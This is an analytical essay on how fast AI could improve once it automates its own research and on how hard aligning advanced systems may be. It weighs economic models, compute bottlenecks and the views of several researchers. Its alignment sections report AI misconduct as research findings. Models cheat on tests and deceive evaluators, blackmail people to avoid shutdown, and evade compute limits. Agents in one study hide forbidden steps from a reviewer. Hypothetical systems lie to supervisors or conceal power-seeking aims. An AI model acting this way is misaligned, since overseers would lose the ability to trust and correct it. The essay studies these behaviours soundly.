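A planner who knew when AGI would arrive still would not know how quickly AI would improve afterwards. AI companies already use their systems for much of their own research, and if those systems take over the rest, each generation could help build a better one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists who have modeled this process mathematically are less sure, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

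The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but two economists writing for METR (2026) complain that people define the term very differently. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, and others only to one that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the more precise question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

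### The feedback loop as an equation

Let *A* stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If a new method trains an equally good system with half the computation, *A* has doubled. The standard model, which economists first used for innovation in general, is

*g* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of *A*, *R* is research input and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

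If research input grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles where the two effects cancel. Software efficiency then doubles *λ*/*β* times each time research input doubles. This ratio is *r*, the returns to AI research.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

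*g* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

The numbers are easiest to follow with *β* set to 1, so that *λ* equals *r*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, and the total time assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

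| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Total time | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20.2 | 7.6 years | A quarter of the starting pace |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 | 3.8 years | The starting pace |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 2.2 years | Four times the starting pace |

A modest error in *r* can therefore change the forecast from an acceleration to a slowdown, not just shift a date. *β* affects only how sharply the pace changes. With *r* at 1.2 and *β* at 0.5, ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first one instead of 5.8.

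When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. At *r* = 1.2, that time is 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. Nobody takes this literally, because *r* must eventually fall below 1, since chips can only do so much however good the software is. The model describes progress up to a ceiling, and nobody knows how far away that ceiling is.

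### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. It uses the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models to compare each field's research input, measured by the number of people who had published papers in it, with how fast the computation needed for training had fallen.

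Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what the central estimates would mean. The paper's more than twenty authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Averaged across the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

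The 17-month figure is fragile because the formula behind it soon breaks down, giving infinite efficiency less than two months later. By month 17, efficiency is doubling about every two weeks, while a large training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that companies might avoid long runs by repeatedly improving one system after its initial training.

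The average *λ* of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work. Holding *λ* at 1 and leaving *r* unchanged delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

Other errors could change *r* itself, in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements only help at large scale, so part of the measured return to research may come from the added computing power. That would make the estimates too high. The estimates also leave out most of the gains that companies make after initial training, which would make them too low. Counting authors could bias them either way, since a field also benefits from work that its own authors did not publish.

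Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that better software alone could plausibly make AI progress accelerate even if hardware stood still. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate such an explosion in another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to added computing power, then hold computing power constant, so software has to improve twice as fast as before to match the recent overall pace. They still estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

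These results are less independent than they look. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same estimates, published in 2024 by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper with Pachocki and Hinton. The agreement between the results mostly shows what one model implies when applied to one body of data.

### The compute objection

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays the same, chips may become the limit. How soon that happens depends on how easily thinking can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example because researchers choose experiments more carefully. If *σ* is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

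The table uses a common formula that gives thinking and chips equal weight at the start. It shows how much total research input rises when only thinking increases.

| *σ* | Thinking × 2 | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 100 | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Davidson uses the value 0.83 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. This boost fades as ideas get harder to find. With *λ* and *β* both at 1, the pace would be back at its starting level, or lower, once software efficiency had risen about thirtyfold (five doublings), so there would be no intelligence explosion.

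*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for explosive growth depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight on thinking has to exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If *σ* is below 1, *β* has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative *β* fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

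They estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and if companies responded by shifting sharply towards it, computation and labour are good substitutes. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

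The first version of the analysis counts raw computation and gives a *σ* of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest systems, and gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ because the largest systems have grown so much that an experiment near their size has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper.

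The first result makes an explosion possible, and the second practically rules one out. Both standard errors are small, but they only measure scatter around a chosen equation, so they can't be used to choose between the equations.

The data aren't good enough to settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for research computation, OpenAI's in 2024, which was a third of what it spent on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computation went to experiments. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

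Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the largest systems, because the same algorithms also make those systems more powerful. Another reply is that the number of chips per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either chips or researchers becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence against the version in which the number of near-frontier experiments limits progress.

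### What 2026 added

Cunningham and colleagues track the feedback loop through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. This lets them avoid choosing a formula for how cognitive labor and computing power combine. On their estimates, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points, and 1% more research input eventually yields 1% more software efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 0.065-point gain must therefore raise research input by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

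Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period but seems to be strengthening.

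The conclusion depends on how fast software efficiency grows, which they are unsure of. They assume it triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. But if research input has recently grown faster than they assume, the threshold is higher than 15%.

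Much of the evidence on automation comes from the AI companies themselves:

| Measure | Change | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research and development work that Claude completes under only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
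| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computation that goes to running AI on internal coding | 100 times as large, over six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from workers' own reports |

None of these measures the speed of AI progress. The second comes closest, and simple arithmetic shows why even a large share may not do much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. Automation can therefore rise for a long time before progress changes much, and then a few remaining tasks make most of the difference. (The arithmetic leaves out the extra work that companies do only because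 AI makes it cheap.)

Outside checks have so far found a moderate speed-up. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, found that the pace had nearly doubled. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's staff data suggests that gains on real research tasks lag well behind the test scores.

METR also tested agents on a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. This is evidence that adding copies of an AI researcher is not yet like adding people, although the test covered only one task.

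### Gradual, rapid or bottlenecked

In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert expects AI to become far more reliable at many tasks, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. He expects software work to continue under largely the same constraints. Chan and colleagues offer some support for this view, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and that success on benchmarks often does not carry over to real work.

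Another argument for gradual progress is that AI may improve faster at some tasks than at others. Algorithms are easy to test, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work, but this is harder to do in biology and management. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow abilities than in the broad abilities that matter to the economy.

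Gradual progress can still be fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power about tenfold each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, not counting any speedup from AI doing AI research.

People who expect rapid progress start from the size of the new workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models write). An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. Once AI matches expert researchers with the same computing power per task as today, those chips could do the work of about 20 million people, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ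 thousands of researchers.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI can substitute for human researchers, though with slower gains in fields that need long or expensive experiments.

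Higher economic output could also speed up AI progress by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback in its model. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

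Forecasts of rapid progress vary with the question asked. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. These forecasts are compatible because AI could automate research without speeding it up that much.

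In the bottleneck view, progress accelerates and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, cutting that one's computation to zero would only double overall efficiency. A more general worry is that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. If better algorithms help only when a company adds chips, a company with a fixed supply will eventually stop making progress. But companies may have found large-scale algorithms only because they were building larger and larger systems, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that don't need more.

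A burst of progress that later stalls looks the same at first as one that continues. A two- or threefold speed-up over the next year would therefore count against the gradual view, but it would not show whether the burst would last. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve in finite systems, and that nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

### Numbers and equations

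Some of the uncertainty is about parameters. Better records could narrow the estimates of how long the first doubling takes, the value of *r* within the standard model and the 15% threshold. A planner who accepted the model could assign probability distributions to these parameters, as Davidson and Houlden do.

The larger doubts are about the model's structure. The equation assumes that a gain in software efficiency works like hiring more researchers. This holds exactly when the gain reduces the computing power needed to run AI. When the gain makes AI more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. They call this potentially questionable, since many mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models the two effects separately. In its model,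 efficiency adds research input per chip, and capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and large training runs, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

Whether experiments must grow with the largest systems is the most important structural question, because it determines whether *r* matters at all. Until someone settles it, the speed of progress after automation is a case of scenario uncertainty. Planners should treat the gradual, rapid and bottlenecked cases as separate scenarios, since averaging them would give a pace that isn't expected in any of them. They should treat figures like the 60% from Davidson and Houlden as probabilities within the rapid scenario.

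An experiment could reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The survey could detect the case in the first row of the substitution table, where doubling the researchers brings no gain because chips are already a hard limit. But it could not distinguish the other three rows, which predict gains of 40%, 41% and 47%, because managers' guesses are not accurate enough.

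The rows differ clearly only when the amount of thinking increases about a hundredfold, which raises research input to 6, 10 or 35 times its original level, depending on the row. No company could hire that many people for a test, but it could run that many AI agents. Some teams would also need extra computation. If progress stalls with a hundred times as many agents and resumes when they get more chips, chips were the limit. If it doesn't resume, the agents had run out of useful ideas, as may have happened on NanoGPT. Repeating the test on small and large systems would show whether small experiments are enough to guide work at the frontier.

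Only the leading AI companies have the chips and the systems to do this. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, but they expect companies to hesitate to share such measurements, since a company that publishes them alone may help its competitors and attract regulators' attention. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, perhaps with government help. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

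## How hard alignment is

The equations for takeoff speed assume that AI researchers work on whatever their developers want. Genewein and colleagues likewise focus their study of progress beyond AGI on how capable machines will be and when, which they can discuss without settling whether the machines will do what people intend. Forecasters can reasonably set that question aside, but planners can't, because twenty million AI researchers are useful only if they do the work people give them.

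Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. The strategic question is how much of that work, and what kind, would be enough for systems much more capable than today's.

The difficulty of alignment depends on what counts as success, so two people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about whether alignment is hard. Sammy Martin's 2023 essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* distinguishes two standards. Under the stricter one, a method has to keep working however intelligent the systems become. Under the looser one, it only has to align a system powerful enough to reduce the danger from later systems, for example by doing safety research or strengthening computer defences.

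The amount of effort alignment will take is difficult to measure. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to quantify it. One reader who liked the attempt noted that the error bars are very wide, and that a year of one person's research achieves far more now than it did in the 1800s. Most writers instead grade the difficulty by the kind of work needed.

### Two scales of difficulty

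The simpler scale comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.
- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
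- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic gives no probabilities for these scenarios. It takes a "portfolio approach," aiming its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where safety work is most likely to change the outcome. In a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to collect evidence that safety methods fail and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so it wants to act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

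Martin's scale is finer and asks which technique would be enough.

| Level | What would be enough | What goes wrong at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training and instructions | People misuse AI or give it reckless goals |
| 2 | Careful feedback from people | Systems pursue crude stand-ins for what people want, such as a higher share price |
| 3 | Feedback from people, extended by AI-generated feedback | As at level 2 |
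| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work they could not check alone | Systems learn to please their supervisors and mislead them where nobody can check |
| 5 | The same tools, improved by AI researchers | As at level 4 |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a system's internal workings | A system can behave perfectly under supervision and still have a deceptive aim |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Systems change their internal processes to avoid detection |
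| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems extend what they have learned | Abilities jump suddenly and older methods stop working |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind all leading systems | Nobody can align a deep learning system |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin expects big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Good behaviour is sufficient evidence of safety only up to level 3, and experiments on weaker systems are a guide to stronger ones only up to level 7.

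*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a sequel to the essay, illustrates the lower and middle levels. An automated research system once tried to get around limits on its computing use because its objective rewarded only finishing research. It made no attempt to hide this, so the failure belongs to levels 1 to 3. At level 4 or 5, an imaginary assistant called Helper gives accurate answers because it has learned that false ones get caught. When a user asks how a new policy will affect the budget deficit, which no expert can work out, Helper gives the answer its supervisors would like to hear. People will discover the lie when the budget figures arrive. At level 6, an imaginary factory scheduler called Planner has the goal of gaining more computing power for itself. It produces excellent schedules, with no mistakes that would reveal this goal, and waits until it is sure it can take over more computers.

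The scale ranks techniques by the problems they can solve, not by how much work they take. Martin concedes that tools for inspecting a system's internal workings could turn out to be easier to develop than good supervision, in which case a level 6 world might need less effort than a level 4 world. The scale is therefore much better for judging what kind of work is needed than how much.

Strategy depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, misuse is a relatively bigger problem and deserves more of the funding. If it is very hard, research that makes systems look well behaved may hide the danger while making them more useful and more widely used. Martin uses this to explain why safety researchers often complain that everyone more optimistic than they are is just making AI more capable.

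### What each side counts as evidence

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, makes the strongest recent case that alignment is tractable in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025 he was worried because companies had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for completing tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or deceived evaluators. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says has not held up.

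Leike relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI system puts the model into a tempting situation, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and another judges how it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period. Simple fixes also worked. After Anthropic added some training material targeting harmful actions, such as blackmailing people to prevent a shutdown, the rate of such actions fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

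Leike admits that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards of success, and doesn't know why. He gives this less weight because he adopts the looser standard. He argues that Anthropic has to build a system that its staff can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. In his view, that system can work on the rest, so Anthropic does not have to align a superintelligence directly.

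Others are even more optimistic. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post whose author is "fairly convinced" by its thesis, stresses that AI systems have stayed nice and somewhat naive even as companies have applied more and more reinforcement learning. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

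Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, is more pessimistic in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thanks Leike for comments on the essay, so each must know the other's evidence. He also thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that were expected to make alignment hard.

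Supervising an AI system is easy when it is less capable than its supervisor, who can read what it did and see whether it was wrong, but hard when its work is too complex for any person to judge. Developers have found models that behave well for the wrong reasons, but those models wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Hubinger expects later models to hide them better. He also expects the character a model adopts to change as it becomes more capable. A weak model may imitate the scheming computers of fiction, while a stronger one may act on its best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave.

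His largest worry is training that rewards long-term success in the real world, such as running a business for profit. A system trained this way has reasons to gather resources and influence, and to pretend to be aligned until it can act freely. Companies have done little of this training, so he thinks the good results so far are almost no evidence about whether it is safe. He worries less about training on text alone. Early in 2024 he thought there was a 5–10% chance that it would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because models have grown substantially without it happening.

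Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, as Lawfare quotes it, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Part of their case is that developers understand little about what their training produces, and the online material for the book's chapter on AI companies, *Resources for Chapter 11*, has the heading "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They also discount nearly all evidence from the behaviour of present models. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that training an AI to act a certain way while it is young has little bearing on what it pursues once it matures.

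*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no observation could count against his theory. This is a reasonable objection, because the behaviour of today's models can't support a theory that allows them to behave either well or badly. But the theory could still be true, and the claim that current methods will keep working on superhuman systems can't be tested yet either.

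Another objection is that today's models gain a fairly natural understanding of human values by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, made this argument to Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*. This does make today's models different from the alien minds that earlier writers imagined. But a system can understand what people value without caring about it, as a successful con artist does.

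No survey appears to ask AI researchers to place alignment on either scale, so evidence about the range of opinion has to come from interviews and essays. Transformer found large changes of opinion, with arguments in different directions. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that AI-assisted supervision has worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. At the top of Martin's scale, the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the problem has no solution.

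### Ten failures out of ten

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of Leike's plan so far. The experiment had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

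An attempt's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap they closed on each. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

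The best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every fault they reduced bad behaviour in open-ended audits that weren't used to select them. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

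Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison between people and agents fair. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The models being fixed were also much smaller than the systems companies sell, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. However, in separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

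People who think alignment is tractable can argue that AI labour at about $4 an hour now fixes any fault that people can measure, but those who think it is hard can accept all the figures and still argue that measurable faults were never the difficult part. Chen and colleagues chose the faults they studied partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they explicitly separate these faults from tasks that people cannot easily check. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Good scores can therefore come without a general change in behaviour, although the researchers found a way around this problem in their study.

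The researchers detected cheating in about 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The figure doesn't include any cheating the researchers missed.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the success may not extend to the work that matters most. They argue that even AI agents that sabotage nothing could produce a convincing but badly wrong verdict that the next system is safe. Somebody has to judge what a good score on an honesty test implies about a system far more capable than any tested before, and people don't do that reliably. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers also removes the mistakes reviewers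 notice and leaves the ones they don't.

Combining evidence from several tests is also hard because the tests may share flaws. Suppose each of ten tests misses a deceptive system 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that one shared flaw defeats every test, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%, and adding an eleventh test with the same flaw would not lower that minimum. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more flaws than human research does, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Having models replicate important results many times, as Leike suggests, would reduce random errors but not errors that all the copies make.

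### What a passed test shows

A system that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Leike has some evidence that this effect was small in 2025. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations, and removed that data. The finished model was much less aware and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, reducing it should have revealed more misalignment. This is good evidence about one model, as long as Anthropic's measure detected most of the model's awareness. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising evaluations.

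If humans can't check a system's answers, the difficulty remains even if the system never recognises a test. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much good results can reveal about how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is either easy, hard in a way that already shows in current models, or hard in a way that shows only once systems surpass their supervisors. A new model has a 90% chance of passing its audits if alignment is easy, 20% if it is hard and the trouble shows early, and 90% if it is hard and the trouble shows late. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, to three people who see the same pass.

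| Starting view | Easy | Hard, shows early | Hard, shows late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, before | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Optimist, after | 69% | 15% | 15% |
| Undecided, before | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Undecided, after | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Pessimist, before | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Pessimist, after | 11% | 2% | 87% |

The optimist becomes much more confident that alignment is easy, while the pessimist barely moves on that question and becomes more confident that trouble will show late. Neither has made a mistake, because the pass is evidence against early trouble, and each of them moves the probability it loses to the remaining possibilities in proportion to what they already believed. After any number of passes, the optimist would end up about 82% confident that alignment is easy and the pessimist about 11%.

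The result changes if late trouble usually gives some early warning. Suppose a model passes its audits only 60% of the time when hard problems lie ahead. Each pass then shifts the odds towards "easy" by a factor of 1.5, and after five passes the pessimist thinks "easy" and "late" are about equally likely. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether trouble would build up gradually. Leike expects a continuous transition, in which developers can adjust their safeguards with each model. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can tolerate many failures, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. At Martin's level 8, by contrast, the transition is abrupt.

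Alignment difficulty is tied to takeoff speed, since developers have fewer chances to learn from failures if capability rises tenfold between them. Companies use audits to guide training and keep working until a model does well, so a model is likely to pass whether or not it is aligned. Five passes may therefore be much weaker evidence than five independent results.

Ordinary audits can't distinguish "easy" from "hard, shows late", so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Hubinger proposes building models with known hidden faults, including some produced by long-term training, and checking whether tools that inspect the models' internal workings can find them. He thinks this inspection may stay reliable longer than behavioural tests, since a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about its real aims. At Martin's level 7, a more capable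 model would also be better at avoiding those thoughts.

### How deep the uncertainty is

The case for scenario uncertainty is that analysts have a usable list of scenarios, each with its own mechanism and each calling for different action. Some evidence has already changed how likely these scenarios seem. The misbehaviour of early reinforcement-trained models counts against Martin's level 1, and the growth of text-trained models led Hubinger to lower one of his probabilities. But Leike and Hubinger still weigh the same evidence differently after reading each other's arguments, and nobody can say who is right. This kind of disagreement justifies not averaging the scenarios.

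The case for recognised ignorance is that the upper levels of the list name missing knowledge more than they describe a future. Level 8 requires a theory that nobody has, and level 9 requires a method that nobody has invented. No theory predicts what aims a given course of training will produce in a system more capable than its trainers. Writers on every side rely on analogies instead, such as the novice who can't spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves. Analogies can suggest scenarios, but they are a weak scientific basis for them.

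Both cases are right, for different systems. Scenario uncertainty fits AI at about the level of human researchers, which is all that Leike's plan requires at first, because people can still read its work and run experiments that distinguish between some of the possibilities. Recognised ignorance better describes our position on systems whose work nobody can check. Hubinger's research programme is a bet that this ignorance can be reduced before anyone builds such systems. If the evidence can come only from the systems themselves, more study in advance won't help much.

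Uncertainty is much shallower in the near-term version of the question. A developer who asks whether the next model will repeat a known, measurable fault can rank the possible answers by likelihood, and perhaps put rough probabilities on them. The researchers succeeded on all ten faults they tried, but they picked faults that were already easy to measure. If those ten are treated as a random sample of such faults, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74% for faults of that kind.

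Signposts are of limited use to a planner trying to judge how hard alignment is. Misbehaviour that gets harder to remove with each model would be a clear reason to slow down, but continued good behaviour would be a less clear reason to speed up, since we would expect it in both the easiest and the hardest scenarios. In a published statement, OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" and says it will hold back further scaling on its own as needed. Whoever makes that decision may have to do so while every audit still finds no problems.

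## The probability of an AI catastrophe

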